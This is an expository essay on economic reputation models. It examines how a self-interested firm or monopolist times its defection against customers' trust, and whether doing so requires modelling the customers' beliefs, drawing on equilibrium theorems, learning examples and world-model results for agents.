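### Why noisy reviews tempt a trusted firm to cheat

When effort is observable in the product-choice game, there are equilibria in which a self-interested firm makes high effort forever, because one lapse would reveal that it is self-interested. Noise changes this, because a bad review no longer proves low effort.

Take the earlier reviews, which are good two thirds of the time after high effort and one third of the time after low effort, and suppose customers expect a self-interested firm to make low effort. The last column below gives the average damage to the firm's reputation if it makes low effort instead of high effort once:

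| Posterior before the review | After a good review | After a bad review | Average loss from low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 0.5 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 81.8% | 4.3 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 11.1 points |
| 10% | 18.2% | 5.3% | 4.3 points |
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

Low effort always saves the firm 1 today. When the customer's posterior is 50%, the firm also loses much of its reputation. At 99%, the customer will attribute a bad review to bad luck, so the firm loses almost nothing by cheating.

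Mailath and Samuelson report a theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) that if the firm is self-interested, the customers' posterior that it is committed goes to zero with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires that every review can occur after high effort, that each side can eventually work out the other's steady behaviour from the signals, that customers have a single best response to the committed action, and that the firm would want to depart from that action once customers respond in that way.

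The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that the reputation survives. The customers' posterior must converge over time. If it converges to a value above zero when the firm is self-interested, customers must eventually expect nearly the same behaviour from both types, because otherwise they could keep using the reviews to tell the types apart. They therefore expect high effort from either type and buy the customized product regardless of the reviews. The firm eventually becomes confident that they will keep buying it for a long time. Any loss after that is too distant to outweigh the immediate profit from low effort, so the firm cheats. The customers can work out that it will, which contradicts their expectation of high effort.

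The theorem is compatible with the floor on the firm's payoff because that payoff is measured from the first period, and a patient firm may lose its reputation very late. In the product-choice example, Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which the firm earns more than 1.75 on average, yet the game almost certainly settles permanently into low effort and standard purchases. Before then, a lucky run of reviews can lift the posterior back above the original prior, although this becomes less and less likely.

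Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson extended the theorem in 2007 to private signals, such as reviews on a forum the firm can't read. The reputation still disappears, although the firm can at best estimate the customers' posterior. According to Mailath and Samuelson, the proof is the same apart from messier notation. Samuelson's lecture slides *Reputations* (2012) list a similar result for observers who stay for the whole game.

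The private case counts against the stronger version of the view, in which the imitator must know the posterior itself. The firm in the proof decides to cheat because it has become confident about what customers will buy. It doesn't need to know whether customers are 90% or 99% sure of the firm. The theorem does support the weaker claim that the observer's trust creates the temptation to cheat.

### Effort that follows the posterior

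Faingold and Sannikov (2011) give the most complete description of a firm managing its reputation, in an example that Mailath and Samuelson retell. Time is continuous. The firm chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, and a large population of customers choose service levels between 0 and 3. The customers see the product's quality X, which follows

dX = a dt + dZ,

where dZ is random noise. Each instant, the firm earns the average service level minus its effort. Without any doubt about its type, the only equilibrium has zero effort forever. Customers could threaten to buy less after bad results, but over very short periods the results are so noisy that they would punish an innocent firm too often, and the threat loses its force.

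Now add a small chance that the firm is committed to an effort of 1. Faingold and Sannikov proved that there is a unique sequential equilibrium. In it, the posterior μ is the state variable, the one number through which the past affects current behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the change in the posterior as

dμ = μ(1 − μ)(1 − a(μ)) (dX − m dt),

where a(μ) is the effort that customers expect from a self-interested firm and m is the average effort they expect from the two types together. The last bracket is the surprise in the quality they see. The factor μ(1 − μ) determines how much they learn from it. It is largest at one half and shrinks to zero at both ends, as in the table of reviews.

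The firm therefore works hardest when its reputation is middling. It makes little effort when its reputation is very high, because more effort would hardly change what customers think, and it gives up on persuading them when its reputation is very low. A more patient firm works harder at every level of reputation. As its patience increases, its payoff approaches 2, which is the customers' best response (3) minus the cost of full effort (1).

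A firm that knew its customers' posterior would still need to know how they learn, because the same posterior can call for opposite actions. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2012) in which a firm invests in the quality of its product, and chance redraws that quality from time to time. If customers learn only from breakthroughs that a bad product can't produce, such as a drug's dramatic cure, a firm that invests at all may do so only while its reputation is low. If they learn only from breakdowns that a good product can't suffer, the firm may invest only while its reputation is high, to protect it, and stop once it is low.

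### Whether the posterior has to be in the player's head

In game theory, a strategy lists what to do after every possible history. A theorist who writes the strategy as a function of the posterior may only be using the posterior to group histories that call for the same action. The player could follow the list without thinking about what the observer believes.

The chain-store game shows how easily he could do this. As long as the monopolist has never given in, the posterior is the larger of the prior and bᵏ⁻¹, where k is the number of the last entrant who came in. A monopolist facing a 10% prior could therefore carry a card listing the odds of fighting for each number of entrants left and each possible date of the last fight. He would act exactly like a monopolist who tracks the entrants' beliefs using Bayes' rule. Pei's sellers could do something similar, because in the phase when buyers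 are learning, a seller's reputation depends only on how many times she has chosen high and low effort, so she needs a tally of each and the right instructions for using it.

Some of the models also make the strategy depend on the posterior by assumption. According to Mailath and Samuelson, Benabou and Laroque's opportunist eventually reveals his type in any Markov perfect equilibrium, where players can respond to the past only through a chosen state, such as the posterior. (The posterior may approach zero without ever reaching it, in which case he is never fully found out.) Faingold and Sannikov's result is stronger evidence because they derived the dependence on the posterior instead of assuming it.

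Kreps and Wilson considered themselves lucky to find an equilibrium in which the posterior sums up everything relevant about the past, and they warn that this isn't generally possible. If keeping an entrant out is worth less than the cost of one fight (*a* below 1), an entrant's decision near the end of the game depends on the last few rounds of play as well as on the posterior. A monopolist who tracked only the posterior would then lack information he needed to predict the entrant's decision.

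The card is right for a 10% prior but wrong for a 1% prior, and the monopolist could not tell from reading it that he had the wrong one. Whoever wrote it must have known the prior or had enough experience with similar entrants to find odds that worked. So the equilibrium models show that the best time to defect depends on information about the observer's belief, but they do not show that the imitator has to represent that information as a belief.

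The two kinds of monopolist would act differently if the entrants' beliefs changed while the monopolist's record stayed the same. Suppose a trade magazine surveys the six remaining entrants and reports that they now put the chance of a strong monopolist at 1% instead of 10%. A monopolist who models their beliefs can immediately lower his chance of fighting the next entrant from 100% to about one in three. A monopolist with the card would carry on as before, because the card doesn't list the survey as an event.

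## The view that trial and error can find the timing without beliefs

The third view is that an imitator can find the best time to defect by trial and error, without representing the observer's belief. Whoever wrote the monopolist's card, for example, may have had no theory of entrants and simply kept the odds of fighting that had earned the most in the past. This view matters most for imitators that may be unable to reason about beliefs, such as cleaner fish and simple learning programs.

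### Replacing the belief with the record

Kreps and Wilson write the entrant's posterior as a function of the history of play. A belief-based rule takes that posterior and returns an action, so combining the two gives a rule that goes directly from history to action. Every belief-based rule therefore has a history-based equivalent that chooses each action with the same probability after every history.

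Suppose a firm follows the rule "make low effort once the customer is 90% sure of me". The customer starts with a 10% prior that the firm is committed to high effort, and she expects a self-interested firm to make high effort 40% of the time. Each round of high effort then multiplies the odds that the firm is committed by 2.5. Her posterior is about 81% after four such rounds and 92% after five, so the firm would behave the same way if it followed the rule "make low effort after five rounds of high effort". With a 1% prior, the number would be eight. The prior is built into the history-based rule through this fixed number, and the firm needn't know where the number came from.

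The equivalence also holds when the firm can't read its customers' reviews. Any estimate it makes of their posterior has to come from its own records, and a rule that uses those records directly can match any rule that uses the estimate.

The reverse isn't true, because a history-based rule can treat two histories differently even if they leave the observer with the same posterior. Players sometimes need this freedom, for example near the end of the chain-store game when *a*, the value of keeping an entrant out, is below 1, the cost of a fight. In the main version of the game, an undecided entrant stays out with probability 1/*a*, so a fight earns back exactly what it cost. If *a* were 0.4, she would have to stay out with probability 2.5, which is impossible. The chain store would have to recover the cost over several markets, so entrants would have to take account of what happened in the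 last few. Kreps and Wilson put the number of markets that matter at the smallest whole number *j* for which *ja* exceeds 1, which is three if *a* is 0.4.

The equivalence guarantees that a good history-based rule exists, but it does not guarantee that a learner will find it. Each round of the product-choice game has four possible results, so by the start of the tenth round there are 262,144 possible histories, too many for anyone to learn the best response to each by trying them all. The posterior reduces each history to a single number. A learner without it needs some other short summary, such as the round number and whether he has cheated yet.

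### A firm that learns when to stop

Suppose a firm deals with one customer for ten rounds, then with a new customer for ten rounds, and so on. The payoffs are those of the product-choice game, without discounting. Each customer buys the standard product in rounds 1 and 2, the customized product in rounds 3 to 8, and the standard product again in rounds 9 and 10. If she ever sees low effort, she buys the standard product from then on.

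The firm knows none of this. With each customer, it puts in high effort up to some round and low effort from then on, and adds up its profits. The last column of the table shows what it would earn if customers went back to the standard product in round 7 instead of round 9.

| First round of low effort | Total if customers withdraw at round 9 | Total if customers withdraw at round 7 |
|---|---|---|
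| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 13 | 13 |
| 7 | 14 | 12 |
| 8 | 15 | 11 |
| 9 | 14 | 10 |
| 10 | 13 | 9 |
| Never | 12 | 8 |

A firm that defects at round 8 earns nothing in the first two rounds, 2 in each of the next five, 3 in round 8, and 1 in each of the last two. Its total is 15, the highest available. If all customers behave alike, the firm can discover this by trying each stopping round once.

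If the firm can't tell its customers apart, it has to go by average earnings. Suppose one customer in four withdraws at round 7 and the others at round 9. Defecting at round 8 then earns 15 from three customers and 11 from the fourth, or 14 on average. Defecting at round 7 averages 13.5, and defecting at round 6 earns 13. After enough customers the firm will settle on round 8, and it may never find out that there were two kinds of customer.

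Selection could produce the same rule even if no firm learned anything. Suppose many firms each have a fixed stopping round, and the more profitable ones expand. Firms that stop at round 8 would gradually take over the market.

Whether trial and error finds the timing, however, depends on the firm's starting habit. A firm that has always copied the committed type earns 12, and as it moves its first low effort earlier one round at a time, it earns 13, 14 and then 15. A firm that has always cheated earns 10. If it works honestly for one round first, it earns 9, with two rounds it earns 10 again, and only with three does it gain. So if it changes its habit one round at a time and keeps only the changes that raise its earnings, it will go on cheating.

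The customers' behaviour could come from a belief that the firm never considers. Suppose a customer has a 5% prior that the firm is committed. She expects a self-interested firm to make high effort 40% of the time in rounds 1 and 2, and then to copy the committed type through round 8. After two good rounds her posterior is about 25%. It stays there while she expects high effort from both types, and she buys the customized product. In round 9 she expects a self-interested firm to cheat two times out of three, so she puts the chance of high effort at just under one half. In round 10 she expects a self-interested firm to cheat for certain. She therefore buys the standard product in both rounds. The firm has found its best response to her purchases from its profits.

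### What the learner depends on

A single lapse ends a customer's trust, so the firm can test its timing only once per customer and needs many customers to find the right timing by trial and error. The monopolist in the chain-store game can give in only once, so he can't try giving in at a different market.

Trial and error also preserves the firm's profit only if customers don't share their memories. The customer just described expects copying through round 8, but the firm cheats her in that round. If customers compared notes, they would start to withdraw at round 8, and the firm's best plan would be to defect at round 7, for 14. If they learned that too, the firm's best payoff would fall to 13, and it would fall by another 1 with each further step. Once customers withdrew at round 4, the firm could earn no more than 10, which is what it would get by cheating from the start. Selten derived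 the same unravelling by backward induction, but here it results from customers' experience.

Finally, customers' responses have to stay the same long enough for the firm to learn its timing. If customers begin to withdraw at round 7, a firm in the habit of defecting at round 8 earns 11 per customer instead of a possible 13 until it relearns when to defect. Even if the firm could see each order before choosing its effort, and switched to low effort as soon as a customer withdrew, it would earn only 12. To earn 13, it has to defect in round 6, before the customer has done anything unusual.

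### Changing the prior but not the record

The trade magazine's survey suggests a general test of whether an imitator models beliefs. The tester changes the prior and tells the imitator, leaves the record of play as it was, and checks whether the imitator's behaviour changes at once, before any observer has acted differently.

A second survey figure makes the test more precise. With six entrants left, the weak monopolist should fight the next one for certain as long as the prior is at least 1/32, or about 3%. A reported fall from 10% to 5% should therefore not change what he does, but a fall to 1% should. A monopolist who becomes timid at any bad news would react to both.

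The result is informative only if someone announces the change to the firm. In the ten-round example, customers who withdraw at round 7 behave exactly like the others through round 6. Without a warning, even a firm that models beliefs has no reason to defect early with the first such customer, so a slow response to an unannounced change is not evidence against belief modeling.

The news must also be unfamiliar. If the magazine has published its survey for years, a monopolist may have noticed that entrants get bolder after a low figure. "Give in sooner after a low survey" is then a history-based rule that includes the survey as one more visible event. His response to the first survey he ever sees is much better evidence that he models entrants' beliefs.

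The news must also concern what observers think. If a firm hears that customers will leave at round 7, it can move its defection to round 6 using only a forecast of their behaviour. But if it hears that customers now think dishonest firms start cheating in round 7, it has to use that belief to work out what they will do.

### The objection that competence requires a model

Cyberneticists and AI researchers have argued that anything that controls its surroundings well enough must contain a model of them. If they are right, the successful learner may have a model of his customers even if he didn't try to build one.

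Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) gave this idea its best-known form. Their regulator responds to events in a system, and the event and response together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy. A regulator that responds to the same event with actions that lead to different outcomes can reduce the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is more common overall, so the best regulator always produces the same outcome from a given event. It might still choose at random between actions that lead to that outcome, but always taking one of them is simpler and works equally well. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to the same event with the same action.

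Conant and Ashby use "model" here to mean only that the regulator's actions are a mapping of the system's events. The rule "high effort through round 7, then low effort" is such a mapping, and so is the monopolist's card if it gives a definite answer to each event. Neither has to contain anything about what customers or entrants believe. Conant and Ashby also note that the theorem holds only while the system's statistics stay roughly constant, and that the mapping must change when those statistics do. The learner needs the same stability in the system's statistics.

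Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original theorem leaves out good regulators that are unnecessarily complex. They prove instead that whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within some set of acceptable states, an outside analyst can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as it receives new input. However, the analyst supplies these beliefs, and they may be trivial. An analyst could say that the firm in round 8 believes the customer is about to leave, but could say the same of a firm that reads its instructions off a card, so we can't use this interpretation to determine which firm is modeling the customer.

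### What general agents have to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a stronger version of the objection in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that can achieve many different goals, each a sequence of steps, in an environment it fully observes. They prove that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for which goals can work out how the environment responds to its actions. They offer this as an answer to the view, which they trace to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of the world.

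The method is to give the agent pairs of incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose we want to know the chance that a customer buys the customized product after five good rounds. We let the firm aim either for at most *k* of 20 such customers to buy it or for more than *k*. A competent firm will pick the easier goal. If we raise *k* from zero and the firm switches to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches 15, the chance is about three quarters.

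The estimate gets better as the agent masters longer goals. Let P be the true probability of some response, *n* the greatest number of steps in a goal, and *r* the agent's failure rate, which means that its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − *r* times the best possible. The error in the estimate of P is then at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − r)) ].

With P at one half and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and about 2.4 points for goals of 1,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was low even though their agents failed completely at some goals, so the method can work even when an agent doesn't exactly meet the theorem's conditions.

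They also proved that agents who care only about the immediate result of an action needn't know these probabilities. This exception doesn't cover the imitator, whose problem is all about later rounds. But the theorem is about agents that can pursue many goals, and the ten-round firm pursues only one. We can't recover the probabilities of what customers would do in other situations from the firm's habit of stopping at round 8.

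Whether a more general firm's model would cover the customer's beliefs, or only her behaviour, depends on what counts as the state of the environment. If the state is the visible record, the theorem gives the probability of her next purchase given that record and the firm's effort, which is a forecast of behaviour. If the state includes her posterior, the assumption of full observation means the firm can already see it, which takes for granted what the objection was supposed to prove. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables, and they don't claim that the agent uses its model to plan or knows what the model contains.

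The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which may not hold in reputation games. A monopolist who has given in, for example, can never get back to a record without a lapse. The assumption can hold for a firm that gets a new customer every ten rounds, because the firm can start again with each one.

### Hidden beliefs and visible purchases

Later papers drop the assumption that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments with hidden states and to agents that act at random, as long as the goals refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can reach a goal without realizing it, and that an optimal agent need not know the hidden world if the goals refer only to what it observes.

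A firm that cares about profit has a goal of the second kind, because it can see what customers buy. If its task were to make the customer 90% sure of its honesty, it would have a goal of the first kind. So even with hidden states allowed, the theorem gives no reason to think an imitator who only wants sales must know the posterior.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what an agent's memory must contain if it does well on average at predicting what it will observe. Suppose a customer's last purchase was the same in two histories, but she will buy the customized product next with probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. If a firm betting on her next choice has the same memory after both histories, it has to make the same bet, or randomize with the same probabilities, after both. Its average chance of winning will then be 37.5% below the best possible, whatever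 probabilities it chooses. A firm that does better than this must remember some difference between the histories.

The agent doesn't have to remember the difference as a belief, though. Nayebi describes the belief state as only one of the representations that would work. Predictions about observable events would also work, and the firm in the ten-round example needs only a count of the rounds. He also shows that even perfect bets of this simple kind don't generally reveal the agent's probabilities, because a firm would bet the same way at 60% as at 90%. To recover those probabilities, we would have to see the firm choose between the purchase and lotteries with various known chances of winning.

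In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for hidden changes of environment. If two environments require different actions in the same visible state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something different in its memory when it reaches that state. The proof doesn't assume that the agent uses Bayes' rule or has an explicit variable for the environment. In the ten-round example, the firm should stay honest in round 6 if customers withdraw at round 9, but cheat if they withdraw at round 7. A firm that does well with both groups must retain some information from earlier customers, but a record that the last one withdrew in round 7 would be enough.

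These results strengthen the case that a flexible imitator needs to predict behaviour, but they leave open whether he must model beliefs to do so. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. The surveys could provide such a test. Suppose a firm read hundreds of them, with widely varying figures, and each time met customers who acted on the beliefs reported. To do well, it would have to let the latest figure affect when it stopped. It would then hold a number that rose and fell with the customers' prior and use it much as a belief-based rule would. We could test whether the number represented what customers believed, or only what the magazine printed, by letting the firm overhear a customer say that she no longer trusts anyone in the trade.

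## How much payoff the observer's posterior adds

A monopolist who is wrong about what the entrants believe acts differently from one who knows, but he may not earn less. The value of the observer's posterior is the difference between what an imitator can earn by using it and what he can earn with the best rule that ignores it. In the chain-store game, that difference is zero on average.

### Fighting everyone but the last entrant

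To prove that they had found an equilibrium, Kreps and Wilson worked out what the weak monopolist can expect from the rest of the game at every posterior. Suppose an entrant comes in when n are left, and he has never given in before. If he gives in now, he earns 0 in this market and 0 in all later ones. If he fights, he loses 1 now and gets something back later:

| Posterior when she enters | Expected return from later markets | Fighting minus giving in |
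|---|---|---|
| Above zero, up to bⁿ⁻¹ | Exactly 1 | 0 |
| Above bⁿ⁻¹ | More than 1 | Positive |

The return in the first row is exactly 1 because the fight leaves the next entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. She stays out with probability 1/*a*, and keeping her out is worth *a*. If she enters, the monopolist is back in the same position and again expects a net return of zero.

In every market before the last, fighting earns at least as much on average as giving in. A weak monopolist who fights every entrant before the last market therefore does as well as one who computes the posterior at every step, and he only needs to know which market is last. This rule follows directly from payoffs that Kreps and Wilson calculated to check an equilibrium, not to measure the value of information.

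Take their example with a 10% prior and b at one half, and let *a* be 2. With six entrants left, the first three stay out and the monopolist earns 6. Entrant 3 then comes in. If he fights everyone but the last, the game can end in three ways:

| After entrant 3 enters and he fights | Probability | Earned from the last three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant 2 stays out, entrant 1 enters | 1/2 | −1 + 2 + 0 = 1 | 7 |
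| Entrant 2 enters and he fights, entrant 1 stays out | 1/4 | −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 | 6 |
| Entrant 2 enters and he fights, entrant 1 enters | 1/4 | −1 − 1 + 0 = −2 | 4 |

His average total is 6. If he gives in to entrant 3, he gets 6 for certain. Knowing the posterior could help him avoid risk, but it can't raise his average.

The same is true at a 1% prior, where the equilibrium monopolist usually gives in to the sixth entrant from the end. Fighting and giving in both earn 0 on average, so a monopolist who fights her because he wrongly thinks the prior is 10% loses nothing. But if the prior is 10% and entrant 6 comes in by accident, fighting loses 1 and preserves 4 from the next two markets, so a monopolist who gives in because he thinks the prior is 1% forgoes a net gain of 3. A monopolist who is unsure about the prior should therefore fight.

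He does need to know that the entrants have some doubt about him. If the prior is zero, each fight lowers his payoff by 1 and gains him nothing later. The entrants must also respond as they do in equilibrium. If entrant 2 stayed out only one time in four after a fight, fighting entrant 3 would lower his payoff by 0.5 on average. To avoid that loss, he would have to know how often entrants stay out after a fight, which he could learn by watching them. The rule still holds with discounting as long as the discount factor is above 1/*a*. Kreps and Wilson note that discounting then changes only the entrants' odds of staying out. At a discount factor of 0.9, an undecided entrant has to stay out 56% of the time instead of 50% to make up for his loss from the last fight.

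But weak monopolists cannot all follow the rule, because entrants would then learn nothing from a fight. The entrants' beliefs are correct only if weak monopolists as a group fight with the right probability.

If 100 monopolists face entrant 3, 10 of them strong and 90 weak, and 30 of the weak ones fight, then 40 fight in all and a quarter of those are strong, as the equilibrium requires. If 10 of those 30 also fight entrant 2, half of the remaining fighters are strong, also as required. So 60 of the weak monopolists could have a fixed habit of giving in at entrant 3, 20 at entrant 2 and 10 at entrant 1, and they would all earn the same on average. The mix of habits in the population has to fit the entrants' beliefs, but none of the weak monopolists would have to randomize, know the posterior or work out the mix.

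### Whether to start at all

Information about the observer's belief is more useful to a firm deciding whether to start building a reputation. In the product-choice game with a discount factor of 0.9, constant high effort guarantees a payoff of about 1.06 if the prior is 1%, but only 0.77 if it is 0.1%. A firm that never tries to build a reputation gets 1. The guarantee therefore justifies the effort only when the prior is 1%, even though the firm's record is blank in both cases.

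The cutoff depends on patience. Since the prior limits how many customers can buy the standard product despite constant high effort, the firm can work out how many such purchases it could afford before its guarantee falls below 1:

| Discount factor | Standard purchases the firm can afford | Prior must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 in 16 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 in 128 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 1 in 16,384 |
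| 0.99 | 68 | 1 in 590 billion billion |

At 0.8, the firm has a strong reason to find out whether customers put the probability that it is honest at 5% or 10%. It has no reason to find out at 0.99, because any prior a real customer might hold is large enough.

These guarantees cover the worst case of customer behavior. A firm facing a 0.1% prior might still sell the customized product from the first round, because customers may expect even a self-interested firm to behave well for now. The firm could test this by making high effort for three rounds and giving up if nobody has bought the customized product. If nobody would ever have bought it, the firm earns 0 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after. Its average discounted payoff is then 0.73 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.97 at a discount factor of 0.99. Knowing in advance that the attempt was hopeless would have raised that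 average by 0.27 and 0.03, respectively. Even then, the firm would not need to follow the posterior afterwards, because it would use the information only once, to decide whether to begin.

### The most an informed imitator can earn

A patient firm's payoff also has an upper limit. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* gives lower and upper bounds on what a long-run player such as the firm earns in any equilibrium. If the outcomes observers see statistically identify his strategy, then for nearly all payoff functions both bounds approach the same number as he becomes more patient. This number is the most he could get by publicly committing to any strategy, including one that randomizes.

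The upper bound applies to an imitator who knows the prior and the equilibrium, and can therefore use everything his signals reveal about the observer's posterior. The lower bound is the payoff he gets by copying a commitment type while ignoring the observer. If the two bounds meet, a very patient imitator can gain almost nothing from the posterior. This conclusion about knowledge is a short inference from Fudenberg and Levine's result, which is about payoffs.

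In the product-choice game, the limit on the firm's payoff is 2.5, which the firm approaches if customers know that it exerts high effort just over half the time. The firm can be sure of getting close to this by copying a commitment type only if customers give some probability to types with the right frequencies of high effort. Mailath and Samuelson's condition is that the set of commitment types includes types arbitrarily close to every possible mixture of actions.

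The closer the frequency is to one half, the more patience the firm needs, and the relative-entropy bound from the copying argument shows how much. The table assumes that customers see effort directly and give a 1% prior to whichever type the firm copies:

| Share of high effort copied | Payoff once customers expect it | Limit on average number of standard purchases | Guarantee at δ = 0.999 | Guarantee at δ = 0.99999 |
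|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 6 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Two thirds | 2.33 | 81 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| 55% | 2.45 | 919 | 0.61 | 2.43 |
| 51% | 2.49 | about 23,000 | 0.49 | 2.03 |

A firm with a discount factor of 0.999 should copy the two-thirds type rather than the 55% type. To choose well, it has to know roughly what prior probability customers assign to each type. After choosing, it can draw its effort at random every day without tracking customers' beliefs.

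If the only commitment type always makes high effort, and everyone sees the firm's effort, the firm can't reach 2.5. Li and Pei (2020) show in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* that a patient firm then earns approximately 2 in every equilibrium. Once customers know the firm is self-interested, they buy the customized product only if they think high effort is likely enough. High effort must therefore be one of the firm's best choices on those days, and it earns at most 2. Any other plan the firm is willing to follow must earn the same. Before customers know, the firm can gain by surprising them with one lapse, but a single day's gain adds little to a patient firm's payoff.

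The firm's behaviour can vary a great deal while its payoff stays at 2. With the payoffs used here, Li and Pei's formula allows the discounted share of high effort to be anything from one third to 100%. At the lower end, the firm sells the customized product two thirds of the time and makes high effort on half of those orders, earning an average of 2.5 on them. The rest of the time, it makes low effort, customers buy the standard product, and it earns 1, which brings the overall average to 2. In the equilibria that Li and Pei construct, a firm that has raised its average above 2 by cheating then faces standard purchases until the average falls back to 2, so it earns no more than a firm that never cheats.

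### Customers who go by averages

The upper bound assumes that customers correctly anticipate how the firm's effort will vary over time. *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning* (Jehiel and Samuelson 2011, a working paper published in 2012) drops this assumption. Its customers know how often a self-interested firm chooses high effort on average, but they reason as if it did so at a constant rate. They still use Bayes' rule to infer which type of firm they face, but they consider only how many times the firm has chosen high and low effort, not the order. Jehiel and Samuelson defend this as a fair picture of the information people have, because product reviews and ratings make it easy to find out how good a firm is on average but much harder to find out when it was good.

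Unlike the honest firm in the earlier examples, each commitment type makes high effort with some fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1, so one lapse never proves that a firm is self-interested. Customers buy the customized product when they have seen enough high effort to offset the low effort. A patient firm first brings its record to the point where customers are just willing to buy, making high effort if they start out too suspicious and low effort if they start out more trusting than necessary. From then on, it makes low effort whenever it can do so without losing the next sale, and high effort otherwise.

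The customers keep buying the customized product, and in the limit the firm works half the time, so it averages 2.5. It can do this even if no commitment type the customers consider works half the time, by keeping them unsure whether it is a type that works more often than that or one that works less. Mailath and Samuelson's version of the example has at least one type of each kind. Jehiel and Samuelson found that, for any fixed discount factor, customers never settle on the firm's type, however much data they collect, because the customers' model of the firm is wrong.

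A cruder customer shows what the firm has to know. Suppose she buys the customized product whenever at least half of all past orders got high effort, and also on the first day. Four rules give the firm these long-run averages:

| Firm's rule | What the rule uses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | Nothing | 1 |
| Low effort after a customized purchase, high effort after a standard one | The last purchase | 1.5 |
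| Always high effort | Nothing | 2 |
| Alternate, starting with high effort | The date | 2.5 |

The second rule does badly because the firm cheats until the customer leaves, and then has to work without reward to bring her back. The alternating firm earns 0.5 more than the firm that always copies honest behaviour, though neither looks at the customer. But whoever chose the alternating rule had to know her cutoff, or try several patterns and keep the best.

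With Jehiel and Samuelson's more sophisticated customers, the boundary depends on the prior and the list of types, so a fixed pattern may start in the wrong place. The firm can manage by counting how often it has chosen high and low effort and looking up the boundary in a table, like the monopolist's card, that someone has prepared for the right prior.

Good timing can be worth much more in other games. Jehiel and Samuelson describe a government that decides whether to audit a taxpayer who decides whether to cheat. The government's payoff comes first:

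| | Taxpayer cheats | Taxpayer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Government audits | 4, −2 | 3, −1 |
| Government doesn't audit | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

If taxpayers understand the government's strategy, the government can earn a payoff of at most 3.2, which it gets by auditing at random four times in five. A reputation for auditing more often would make taxpayers honest, but the extra audits would waste money. If taxpayers instead go by the average audit rate, a patient government can earn almost 4. It still audits about four times in five, but it does so when the taxpayer is about to cheat and not when she is about to be honest.

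Suppose a taxpayer is honest whenever the share of audits so far is at least 80%. After 4 audits in 5 years, she is honest, and the government skips the audit. The share falls to 4 in 6, so she cheats for the next four years. The government audits her in each of them, which brings the share back to 8 in 10, and then skips another year. It earns 4 every year by following this five-year cycle. If it audited at the same rate but in random years, it would earn 3.2. The extra 0.8 comes entirely from predicting in which years she will cheat. The government can make that prediction by counting past audits, without knowing what the taxpayer believes about it.

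### Customers who are learning algorithms

The crude customer and this taxpayer both follow fictitious play, a learning rule in which a player treats the frequencies of the other side's past actions as the true odds and responds to them. Neither has a belief about types. Jehiel and Samuelson were surprised to find that, in every game with two actions per side, a patient player's best equilibrium payoff against their Bayesian customers equals what he would earn by exploiting fictitious play. An imitator who assumed those customers simply averaged past actions would be wrong about how they think but would lose nothing in the long run.

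Other learning algorithms are harder to exploit. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied how a player should act against a learner with no regret. In the product-choice game, a customer's regret is the extra amount she would have earned by buying the same product in every round, given the effort the firm made. Her algorithm has no regret if her regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the firm does.

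Suppose a firm makes high effort in each of 10,000 rounds, and the customer's algorithm keeps her total regret below 200. She earns 3 from a customized purchase and 2 from a standard one, so each standard purchase adds 1 to her regret. She therefore makes fewer than 200 standard purchases, and the firm averages more than 1.96 per round. This argument has the same form as the one that counts a Bayesian customer's surprises, but it requires no commitment type or prior, and the firm doesn't have to know which algorithm she uses.

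The firm can also average more than 2 without knowing the customer's posterior. If it chooses high effort at random two thirds of the time, the customer loses a third of a unit on average with each standard purchase, so she can make at most 600 of them. The firm then averages at least 2.21. Over a longer game, it could choose high effort closer to half the time, and its average would approach 2.5.

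Knowing the algorithm wouldn't get the firm more than 2.5 here. If the customer has no regret, buying the customized product when she did can't have left her much worse off than always buying the standard one. The firm must therefore have made high effort in at least about half of the rounds when she bought the customized product, so it averaged at most about 2.5 in those rounds. It earned at most 1 in the others. By the same reasoning, the government could get at most 3.2 against a taxpayer with no regret. This limit doesn't apply to the taxpayer who follows fictitious play, because she does have regret. She loses 1.6 a year under the five-year calendar and would have lost only 0.8 a year by always being honest.

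This protection can fail when the customer has more than two choices. Suppose a firm sells a premium and a basic product, and the customer can also shop elsewhere. The firm's payoff again comes first:

| | Premium | Basic | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | −4, 1 |
| Low effort | 6, −4 | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |

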